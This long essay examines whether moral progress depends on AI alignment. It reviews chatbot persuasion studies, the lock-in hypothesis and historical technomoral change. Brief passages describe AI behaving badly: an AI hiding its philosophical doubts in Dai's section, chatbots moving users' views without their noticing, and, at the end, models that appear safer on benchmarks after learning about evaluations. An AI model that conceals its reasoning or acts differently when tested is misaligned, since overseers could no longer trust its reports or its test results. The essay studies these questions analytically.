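The most general argument against convergence is that it could fail whether or not there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, they may be very strange to us. People might refuse to learn them, or learn them and do nothing, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no such facts, nothing guarantees that people who start from different intuitions will reach the same view. Even two people who conclude that only pleasure matters could disagree about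 which of countless possible experiences is best.

This argument makes complete convergence seem unlikely, but it matters most to people with a very demanding standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small disagreements could lose much of it. But people can agree that pigs shouldn't live in crates without agreeing about the best kind of bliss. Correcting false beliefs about pigs through reflection would also tend to move people's views in the same direction. MacAskill used to think that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now says 5–10%, mainly because people who don't converge might still trade and compromise.

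### What happens when people take moral advice from AI

We can't predict from experiments on current AI systems how people would respond to a superintelligence, but these experiments do show some ways AI affects moral views. It matters whether each experiment measured opinions, reasoning or behavior, because people who change their opinions may not reason any better, and better reasoning may not improve their behavior.

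Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than harm, and in the other half the benefit would be too small to justify the harm. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves separates their concern for consequences from their attachment to rules, which a single answer mixes together. If *C* is the share of harms they reject when the benefit is small and *I* is the share they reject when it is large, the strength of their concern for consequences is *U* = *C* − *I*, and the strength of their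 attachment to rules is *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 90% of the harms with small benefits and 50% of those with large ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for. Lyu and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. A difference of 0.90 means a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 74% of the time. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

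A second experiment asked 274 Americans about 11 imaginary new policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. It seems to have made people warier of change in general, since it hadn't discussed any of the policies. The other chatbot had no such effect. Participants only said how they would vote, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would behave differently.

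It also doesn't show moral improvement, because philosophers have argued for centuries about which of the two inclinations is better. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, show even more clearly that AI can move people's views in whichever direction it argues. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated high and for strictness on acts they had rated low. Among the 26 people who had given any low ratings, those ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. In the full follow-up sample of 47, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

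Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, so some of this change might have happened without the chatbot. The acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot already had average ratings near the middle, so they are an imperfect comparison. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The effect was also smaller on their overall measure of persuasion (*d* = 0.18 at first and 0.41 after two weeks), and people's views about how much to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

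### Following advice and understanding it

These changes would be less worrying if people made them because they had weighed the chatbot's reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three studies of everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. People trusted human advisers more than AI but found them no more persuasive. It made no difference whether the AI had given good or bad answers earlier. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People seem to check that advice isn't ridiculous and then follow it.

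Older dilemmas produce much the same result. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether to sacrifice one life to save five. *Robots in the moral loop* describes 62 military cadets who had spent three months with either a human or a robot adviser. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their decision. When the adviser then gave advice based on moral rules, 28 of those 30 changed again. Human and robot advisers had almost the same effect, so this deference is not specific to machines.

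Someone with poor judgement may treat others better by deferring to a wise adviser. But this person will do worse again if the adviser changes, and won't be able to tell when the adviser is wrong. These problems matter more with AI than with a friend, because the same system may advise hundreds of millions of people.

An AI that asks questions might avoid the problem. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,173 Americans discussed a contested policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The AI groups had better discussions than the video groups (*d* = 0.31) and the writing groups (*d* = 0.27),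 especially when members disagreed. A *d* of 0.31 is a small improvement. It means that a randomly chosen AI group would have a better discussion than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time.

The scores reflected how well people justified their views, how much they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for agreement. These scores are a closer measure of better reasoning than changes of opinion are. However, the language model that questioned participants also graded the discussions, so it might have favoured a style it had encouraged. Li and colleagues found that its grades agreed well with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether people went on to reason better elsewhere.

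Some of the best evidence about conduct comes from *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab about two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. Socratic conversations with an AI made people with extreme views on issues such as abortion and handguns more moderate and led them to donate more across party lines. Their arguments didn't improve, and they seem to have moderated because they considered other perspectives more. Only some of the effects lasted a month. Moderation makes compromise easier, but it isn't always moral progress, because an extreme view can be right, as the view that every slave should be freed immediately was in the United States of 1800.

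Questions also can't supply facts that a person doesn't have. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways for AI to help people answer factual questions. When people changed their answer after a direct statement, the new answer was right 55.8% of the time, compared with an average of 33.1% across all the methods. Socratic questions changed the fewest answers and often led people to wrong ones. An AI may therefore have to tell people about conditions on pig farms and use questions to help them decide what to do about those conditions.

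An AI that challenges people isn't always better than one that supports them. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups with a supportive AI teammate backed up their moral claims slightly more often than groups without AI, scoring 0.86 on average against 0.76. A contrarian teammate made no detectable difference. But support can easily turn into flattery, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel.

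### The lock-in hypothesis

AI also learns its views from the people it advises. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could fix beliefs in place. A language model learns common beliefs from human writing and users' ratings, then repeats them to users, who become more confident in them because they treat the AI as an independent source. Developers then train the next model on what these users write. The beliefs are even more common in this training data, so the new model repeats them more often, and rival beliefs gradually disappear.

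Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people who all want to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes repeated measurements with random errors and combines them with what the AI reports. The AI combines what everyone tells it, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable to one's own.

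Suppose the AI becomes slightly more confident by one unit. Each person's confidence then rises by λ₂, and the AI's rises by λ₁λ₂ for each person when it next listens to them. The original unit has therefore become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, although nobody has learnt anything new. If this factor is below 1, the echo fades and beliefs approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives only at a steady rate. Whatever errors people happened to make early on then become permanent. With 100 people, the results are:

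| Weight the AI gives each person | Weight each person gives the AI | Factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.21 | beliefs settle on an error |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | beliefs approach the truth |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 | beliefs settle on an error |

The first two rows may make lock-in look easier than it is, because the AI adds up 100 people's confidence as if they were independent witnesses. People can then get stuck even if they discount each other's beliefs by almost 90%. In the last two rows, the AI takes an average instead, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The model also assumes that there is a true answer and that everyone keeps getting evidence about it, which may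 not hold for moral questions.

Better alignment could therefore contribute to the problem. The weight λ₁ represents how strongly the AI learns from people's preferences, so an AI that followed its users' opinions more closely would be nearer to the threshold. If it also became more trustworthy in other ways, people would probably give it more weight too.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group eventually settled near one extreme, even when it had started divided. This shows that the mechanism can work with beliefs expressed in words, but the simulated people had only one source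 of advice and saw no new evidence.

For real-world data, they used 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 people over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from specific to general, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

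The trend also turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, attract a narrower range of questions because it is better at some tasks, rather than because of what it had learnt from users. The data also describe the topics people raised, not what they believed about them, and two people who argue for opposite sides on abortion mention many of the same concepts.

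Less diversity can also be an improvement, as it was when almost everyone came to reject slavery. A better test than diversity is whether a minority that is right can still persuade everyone else. An AI that always repeated the majority view would make this much harder, even if the majority were right about most things.

### Can an aligned AI be a good philosopher?

An AI that reasoned well about ethics might notice the majority's moral mistakes. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Wei Dai worries that alignment training could prevent this. He thinks a competent philosopher should be uncertain about what values are, because nobody has settled the question. For example, there may be an objective morality that sometimes conflicts with what people want, and an AI might be obliged to follow that morality instead of its users. An AI that took this possibility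 seriously couldn't be completely sure that it should do what people want.

Training that punishes this doubt could distort the AI's thinking. The AI might become dogmatically certain that no objective morality exists, because that belief fits best with serving people. It might discuss moral uncertainty sensibly but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them, which would be bad philosophy and a serious safety problem.

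Evolution shaped human moral feelings because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and some philosophers conclude that we have little reason to think these feelings are true. Dale and Saad discuss this argument in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. An AI that accepted it might abandon the human values it had learnt. Its developers would want to prevent that, but training the AI to avoid such arguments would make it less useful to anyone who wanted to know whether the arguments were sound.

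The conflict Dai describes isn't inevitable. A lawyer can represent a client faithfully while doubting that the client is in the right. Similarly, intent alignment requires an AI to try to help, which it can do without being certain that helping is right. Dai's worry is more convincing if philosophical beliefs can change an AI's motives, as he thinks they can in current systems. One reader suggests dividing the work among three systems. The first would do philosophical research without acting on it, the second would use that research to plan on people's behalf, and the third would only carry out instructions.

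This might work, but people would still have to judge whether the research was good. They can test an AI's code by running it, but philosophy has no comparable test. AI could therefore become very good at coding long before it becomes wise, which Dai also discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. If so, people would have powerful, obedient AI some time before they had an adviser that could tell them what to do with it.

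### Who should supply the morality?

The simplest response is to build obedient AI and leave morality to people. Developers would then have no special authority over what is right, and people could go on arguing and changing their minds as they do now. The main objection is that people may use obedient AI to entrench their existing beliefs. A government that is sure of its religion could have AI write every schoolbook in the country, which would not improve anyone's moral reflection. Lyu and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on whether an AI that discusses moral questions can leave morality to people. An answer that mentions only consequences favours one kind of moral thinking, even if the developer didn't intend this.

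Another option is to give AI some ethical commitments of its own. It might refuse to help with serious crimes, or point out when its user has overlooked the interests of other people or animals. Such commitments could protect people from a cruel principal, and would give an AI some reason to raise neglected moral problems without being asked. But they also give developers enormous influence. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so one company's moral mistake could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lyu and colleagues call this influence "moral engineering" and ask who should choose the principles.

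In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. They compare most current alignment research to psychology before it began to study happiness as well as illness. An AI trained not to cause harm can still do people little good. Because an AI designed to improve people's lives could become paternalistic, they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. For example, one person could choose an AI that helps them become more patient, while another could choose one that simply follows instructions.

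The proposal's two aims are hard to achieve together. If users decide, a person who wants constant reassurance can choose an AI that provides it, and the result may be little better than obedience. If the AI overrides such choices for the user's own good, it is paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that people should consent to guidance that serves their own higher goals, like someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes. This is reasonable for people who already want to improve, but it doesn't help the animals and strangers affected by people who don't. Laukkonen and colleagues also propose many independent centres of oversight, which would prevent one developer from defining the good life for everyone but wouldn't by themselves change what customers prefer to buy.

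*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions need to be aligned along with AI. Someone may go online hoping for friendship, but the platform records only how often they visit, and investors see only the revenue. An AI that perfectly obeyed the company would help it keep people scrolling. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values. If someone asked for help with their health, an AI might learn that they wanted energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. Such models might also distinguish moral progress from an arbitrary change of taste, because they would record the reasons behind changes such as the rejection of slavery.

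Edelman and colleagues admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. A more basic objection is that their approach could exclude new moral values. They want to constrain "what can count as a value" without telling people which values to hold, by separating values that most people would recognise as legitimate from addictions and passing fads. This would usually be easy, but new moral ideas often look like fads or eccentricities at first. In 1750, most people in Britain might not have recognised concern for the suffering of farm animals as a serious value. A model built on their judgement could have left it out, and every institution that used the model would have found the mistake harder to notice.

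Some combination of these approaches is probably better than any of them alone. An AI could leave most moral decisions to its users while keeping a few public commitments, such as not deceiving them and telling them who else their plans would affect. Its developer would still have to choose those commitments, but people who disagreed could see them and argue against them. Users could also ask for the best case against their own view, though those who most need to hear it may be the least likely to ask. Several companies with different outlooks could also offer competing advisers.

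## What does history show about technology and moral change?

AI advisers are too new for anyone to know how they will affect a society's morals over several generations, but other technologies have been around for much longer. Philosophers call it *technomoral change* when a technology helps to change people's moral beliefs or practices. In the best-known cases the technology did what its users wanted, so they give some idea of what to expect from powerful tools that merely do what their users want.

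### How tools change morals

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, distinguish six ways in which this happens:

| What the technology changes | Example | Effect on morals |
|---|---|---|
| People's options | Ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain stops working | Doctors adopted a new definition of death, and most ethicists accepted ventilation to preserve organs for donation |
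| The cost of an option | Contraception makes pregnancy much less likely | Sex outside marriage became widely acceptable |
| Whom people can have relationships with | Phones and the internet connect distant strangers | People may apply their moral rules to more of humanity |
| What people expect of each other | Mobile phones make everyone reachable | People who don't answer need an excuse |
| The balance of power | Ordinary people can record the police | Officials come under pressure to be more open |
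| What people perceive | Ultrasound shows parents the fetus | Parents may start to see it as a patient or a child |

Danaher and Sætra describe changes in what people believe and do, without judging whether they are improvements. The same device can also have opposite effects. A phone camera can expose police brutality, but it can also expose a girl from a strict religious community who breaks its rules among friends.

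People's behavior can improve without any change in their character. Before about 2000, American car dealers knew much more than their customers and often lied to hurry them into buying. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, lying stopped working and salespeople became more honest, though they probably cared no more about their customers than before.

Some of technology's effects on morality are indirect. Contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable, but some unmarried couples used no contraception or used a method that failed. More children were therefore born to unmarried parents, which reduced the stigma of having children outside marriage. A technology's effects also depend on the moral ideas people already have. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts such as "brain death" and "reproductive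 autonomy" help determine what moral difference a medical technology makes.

Plausible accounts of how a technology changed morals are hard to confirm. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora et al., 2022) suggests that pistols helped to end duelling in Britain. Fighting with swords took years of training that few people outside the aristocracy had. In this account, pistols let businessmen and tradesmen duel too, so duelling no longer marked someone as a gentleman, and people began to find it vulgar. But Robert Shoemaker, the historian who supplied much of the paper's evidence, rejects this explanation because the vast majority of duellists in his London records were still gentlemen. Hopster and colleagues accept that technology is never the only cause of moral change.

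### The plough

The plough is the case researchers have measured most carefully. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that some differences in gender roles began with farming methods. Men and women can share work with hoes and digging sticks fairly evenly. Ploughing takes much more upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so in plough societies men worked the fields and women worked at home. People came to see this division as natural and continued to believe so after they stopped farming.

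In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether ancestral plough use is linked to women's roles today. They estimated the share of each country's citizens whose ancestors used the plough, and allowed for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. Women's labour force participation, which averaged 51%, was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. The share of firms with a female owner was 15 points lower, and women's share of parliamentary seats was 5 points lower. The result for parliament depends on allowing for income, because plough countries tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women.

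Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To check whether the plough itself made gender roles less equal, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Which of these crops will grow depends largely on soil and climate, which beliefs about women couldn't have changed. Places suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough and have less equal gender roles today. This is good evidence that the plough was a cause, provided that land suited to these crops doesn't affect gender roles in some other way.

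Children of immigrants who grow up in the same country live under the same laws and enter the same job market. In Europe and the United States, those whose ancestors used the plough still had less equal views of men's and women's roles, and the women among them worked less. This suggests that families pass the beliefs on.

Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, repeated much of this work. The pattern across countries held up, and the plough didn't predict how many men worked, as one would expect if it affects gender roles. Countries with a history of ploughing also have more folk tales in which men are dominant. The result for immigrants' children became much less precise once Vu allowed traditions to persist more strongly in some groups than in others. The evidence that ploughing affected gender roles is therefore better than the evidence about how the effect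 lasted. *Persistence* (2023), which reviews seven studies of inherited effects like this, finds "moderate evidence" that they are real.

Even taken at face value, the plough explains only a small part of the differences between countries. In 2000, women's labour force participation ranged from 16% in Pakistan to 90% in Burundi. In her newsletter post *3 Things I Got Wrong About Patriarchy*, Alice Evans, who studies gender inequality, compares Greece and Turkey. Both have a long history of ploughing, but Greek women hold 28% of senior posts in government and management, twice the share in Turkey. Evans now puts more weight on male honour, which a woman may threaten by taking a job in town but not by working on the family farm.

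Farmers adopted the plough to get more food, and they got it. Less equal gender roles also followed, without anyone having to want them. These roles weren't permanent, since many Western countries with a history of ploughing became much more equal in the late twentieth century.

### The contraceptive pill

Danaher and Sætra cite an estimate that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Hopster and colleagues report that 29% of Americans in the early 1970s thought premarital sex was "not wrong at all", compared with 55% by the 2010s. The pill may have caused part of this change, but people were also becoming more individualistic and more women were taking jobs. Sexual morality had also loosened in the 1920s, long before the pill.

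Economists have tried to isolate the pill's effect by studying when young women gained access to it. American regulators approved the pill in 1960, and it spread quickly among married women, but it didn't reach many young single women until the late 1960s. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, noticed that female graduates began to marry later and enter professional programmes in larger numbers at about that time. Almost half of those born in 1950 married before 23, but fewer than 30% of those born in 1957 did. Goldin and Katz also compared states whose laws gave young single women different access to the pill. Martha Bailey, using a similar method in *More Power to the Pill*, found that women with legal access before 21 were less likely to have a child before 22 and more likely to do paid work.

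Suppose half of young women marry early in each of two states. One state then gives them access to the pill, and early marriage falls to 40% there and to 46% in the other state, which keeps its old law. Early marriage in the first state would probably have fallen by 4 points anyway, as it did in the second, so researchers attribute the remaining 6 points to the pill. But if the first state legalised abortion at the same time, researchers can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

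Access to abortion spread at about the same time as the pill. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, took both changes into account and found that the pill had fuelled the sexual revolution but had done little to delay marriage and motherhood. Her results suggest that changes in abortion law had a much larger effect on that delay.

The pill helped to change many people's morals, but it existed partly because campaigners had already changed theirs. Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921 because she wanted women to control their own fertility, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded research that led to the pill.

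### The cotton gin

In the 1790s most of the American South could grow only short-fibred cotton, whose seeds are very hard to remove. A person cleaning it by hand might finish a pound a day. Eli Whitney's gin, invented in 1793, could clean about fifty. This made it profitable to grow much more cotton, and planters forced enslaved people to grow and pick it. Between 1790 and 1860, American cotton output rose from a few thousand bales to about four million, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million.

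Slaveholders' moral claims changed too. Many in Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they couldn't safely end. In 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". People find it easier to believe a practice is good when it makes them rich, but Calhoun was also answering an abolitionist movement that earlier slaveholders had not faced.

These figures don't isolate the gin's effect. British factories had new spinning machines and wanted more cotton, the United States was seizing land from Native Americans, and steamboats made it cheaper to ship the crop. Slavery wasn't clearly dying before the gin. In 1787, South Carolina and Georgia insisted that the new constitution protect the import of enslaved Africans for another twenty years. The gin probably made slavery spread faster and further than it otherwise would have, but no one knows by how much.

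Some of the effects on attitudes may have lasted. In *Deep Roots* (2018), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen found that white Southerners tend to express more racial resentment today if they live in counties where more people were enslaved in 1860. They used the land's suitability for cotton to help test whether slavery caused the difference, much as Alesina and colleagues used suitability for wheat.

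Northern states passed laws to end slavery between 1780 and 1804, and later their mills spun Southern cotton. Giving up slavery was easier for them because they couldn't grow cotton. Still, their laws show that people who profited from the cotton trade could choose to end slavery at home.

### Markets and growth

Technology can also affect morals indirectly, by expanding trade or making people richer. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) compared 15 societies. In one of their experiments, a person received about a day's wages and could give any part of it to an anonymous member of the same community. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who buy almost none of their food, gave about a quarter on average. People in rural Missouri, who buy nearly all of theirs, gave almost half. Across the 15 societies, people tended to divide money more equally where they bought more of their food. Those who belonged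 to a world religion also gave more in some of the experiments.

Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, because buyers avoid a merchant who cheats. But people who already treat strangers fairly may also find it easier to trade. The experiment probably underestimates the Hadza's generosity, since they share meat widely in everyday life. The experiment may mainly show how people think they should treat a stranger when money is involved.

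Benjamin Enke (2023) looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone were more prominent in the tales of societies that used money and traded with other communities. Societies near old trade routes showed a similar pattern, which suggests that trade was partly the cause, although missionaries and armies used those routes too. Tales show what people admired, which may differ from how they behaved. Atlantic slave traders sold human beings even though they depended on markets as much as anyone and had to keep their promises to bankers and insurers.

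The economist Benjamin Friedman makes a similar case for growth in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He thinks people compare their lives with their own past and with other people's lives. When most people are living better than they used to, they care less about staying ahead of others and become more tolerant and generous. When incomes stagnate, they guard their position. For example, segregation laws spread through the American South during the hard times of the 1890s, while Congress passed the major civil rights laws after two decades of rapid growth.

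The 1930s fit this theory badly. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which greatly expanded help for the poor. Friedman treats the American case as an exception. With so few countries and periods to compare, an exception this large seriously weakens the theory and suggests that politics can matter more than growth.

If Friedman is right, it matters how fast most people's incomes are rising, not just how rich they already are. This would fit with Americans not giving away a larger share of their incomes as they became richer. It would also mean wealth from AI could do little for tolerance if most of it went to a few owners, or if incomes rose quickly and then stopped rising.

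### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

The abolition of slavery is a good test of whether moral progress follows from material change, because nearly everyone agrees that it was progress. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its new industries no longer needed them. If he was right, abolitionists succeeded mainly because ending slavery would no longer cost Britain much.

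In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher disputed the view that Britain abolished the slave trade out of economic interest. He showed that the trade and the sugar colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. When Britain abolished slavery itself in the 1830s, the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. These facts are hard to explain if Britain was simply following its economic interests.

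Better economic explanations for abolition don't depend on slavery being unprofitable. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whom Hopster and colleagues cite, argues that moral objections to slavery became a practical programme because wage labour offered an alternative that wouldn't leave people much worse off. The historian Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance trade had taught people to consider the distant effects of their actions. Both may be partly right. But the Dutch were rich, traded all over the world and used wage labour at home, yet they never had a large abolition movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

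Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the American Revolution was a large part of why Britons who had long disliked slavery began to organise against it in the 1780s. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after losing the war, Britons could oppose the slave trade to show that their empire still deserved respect. Quakers and evangelical Christians also had their own reasons to campaign. If Britain had kept its American colonies, mainland and Caribbean slaveholders together might have been too powerful to defeat.

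The campaigners then used printing effectively. They published a drawing of the slave ship *Brookes* with hundreds of people packed into its decks, which let Britons see what they had only read about. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in the revolution that began in 1791 in what is now Haiti. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery couldn't last.

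MacAskill draws on this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen. Most of the world abolished slavery within about a century, which counts against his view because it suggests a common cause such as industrialisation. But this evidence is weaker than it would be if countries had decided independently, because Britain used treaties, payments and its navy to press many of them to give up the slave trade.

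Industrialisation doesn't rule out forced labour, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a huge scale. The evidence counts against the idea that wealth and technology would have ended slavery by themselves. Without the British abolition movement, though, some other movement might have ended it later.

The plough, the contraceptive pill, the cotton gin and the printing press changed morals in different directions, and laws and political movements often determined which. These cases can't show how often technology leads to moral progress, because researchers chose them for their striking effects.

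### When the tool can argue

AI may differ from these earlier tools in ways that make history a weaker guide. A cotton gin worked the same way no matter who had picked the cotton, but an AI system managing a plantation could check who had picked it, and could refuse to continue if its developer had trained it to. An AI that was only intent-aligned would run the plantation as its owner wished.

AI can also take part in the arguments that decide how people use a technology. The printing press made copies of the drawing of the slave ship *Brookes*, but people had to come up with the drawing and persuade others to care. AI could have helped the abolitionists do both, though an obedient system would have helped the slaveholders just as much, and they had more money.

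Danaher and Sætra add that AI and robots can become partners in relationships. People may have to decide what they owe to a machine that seems like a friend, a question that did not arise with tools such as the plough. Constant dealings with machines could also change how people see each other. Someone used to machines might start to treat human emotion as a fault to correct.

AI may also give people less time to respond. Gender roles in plough societies developed over many generations, and people had centuries to challenge them through laws and movements, whereas a company can update an AI in days. The leading systems also come from relatively few companies. An abolitionist whose printer refused a pamphlet could try another, but supporters of a new cause may have no alternative if those systems all dismiss it.

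## Can such a dependence be tested at all?

The claim that moral progress depends on alignment is a causal one. Nobody can test it by running this century both with and without aligned AI, just as historians can't rerun the past three centuries without the cotton gin. But the claim should at least be precise enough for evidence to count against it.

### Necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree

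*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines degrees of necessity and sufficiency. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, given that both occurred. A court needs it to decide whether a chemical made a particular worker ill. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that the effect would have occurred if the cause had, given that neither occurred. A health minister needs it to judge how dangerous the chemical would be to healthy, unexposed people.

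Suppose the effect is a gain in cooperation, and its chance is 0.4 if people solve alignment and 0.1 if they don't. These are invented figures. In 100 possible worlds, 40 would then have the gain with alignment and 10 without it. If those 10 would have it either way, alignment makes the difference in the other 30:

probability of necessity = (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75

probability of sufficiency = (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.33

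Someone who believed these figures should therefore say that alignment is fairly necessary for the gain but not very sufficient.

The calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that nothing makes people more likely both to solve alignment and to cooperate anyway. This is doubtful, because people who already cooperate well may be better at solving alignment. Suppose 30% of the worlds that solve it would have had the gain regardless. An observer would still see gains in 40% of the worlds with alignment and 10% of those without. But alignment would have caused the gain in only 10 of every 40 worlds that had both, so the probability of necessity would be 0.25 instead of 0.75.

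The calculation also assumes that alignment never prevents a gain that would have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. It is doubtful too. Rival governments might abandon a treaty once they no longer feared losing control of AI, and obedient AI might help a ruler defeat a protest movement that would otherwise have won. The figures of 0.4 and 0.1 are compatible with anything between these two extremes:

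| What happens in 100 worlds | Alignment never prevents a gain | Alignment prevents as many gains as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with or without alignment | 10 | 0 |
| Gain only with alignment | 30 | 40 |
| Gain only without alignment | 0 | 10 |
| No gain either way | 60 | 50 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.75 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Alignment looks more necessary in the last column, even though it prevents every gain that people would have made without it. A high probability of necessity therefore doesn't prove that alignment is harmless. If there is no confounding, 0.75 and 0.33 are the lowest values these figures allow.

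Researchers can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. Suppose neighbours in a dispute can choose whether to use an AI mediator, and 60% of them settle. If only 50% of similar neighbours settle when they all have to use it, the mediator must have prevented some settlements. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the mediator never prevents a settlement. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on chance. Monotonicity then means that the cause doesn't lower the chance of the effect in any circumstances, and the same test applies.

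### One world and no test for "solved"

Figures such as 0.4 and 0.1 are somebody's judgement, because we have only one world and can't count how often a gain occurs across many. A single outcome would do little to correct that judgement. Suppose you think it equally likely that alignment raises the chance of a gain to 0.4 and that it leaves the chance at 0.1. If people solve alignment and the gain follows, you should become 80% confident that alignment helps. If no gain follows, you should still be 40% confident. Even this calculation assumes that you know the chance without alignment, which you could no longer observe once alignment was solved.

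Comparing countries wouldn't provide a proper control group. A country without aligned AI would still trade with countries that had it, and its people would read their AI systems' output and perhaps fear their armies.

A test would also need a way to tell when alignment has been solved. Großmann cites a proof that no finite set of observations can generally certify an AI system's alignment across an unlimited range of situations. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out checking a simple system that does a narrow job. Even then, a system that passes 10,000 random tests without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. The system may also recognise the tests. In an experiment that Großmann describes, models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks,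 which suggests that such scores can make a model look safer than it is.

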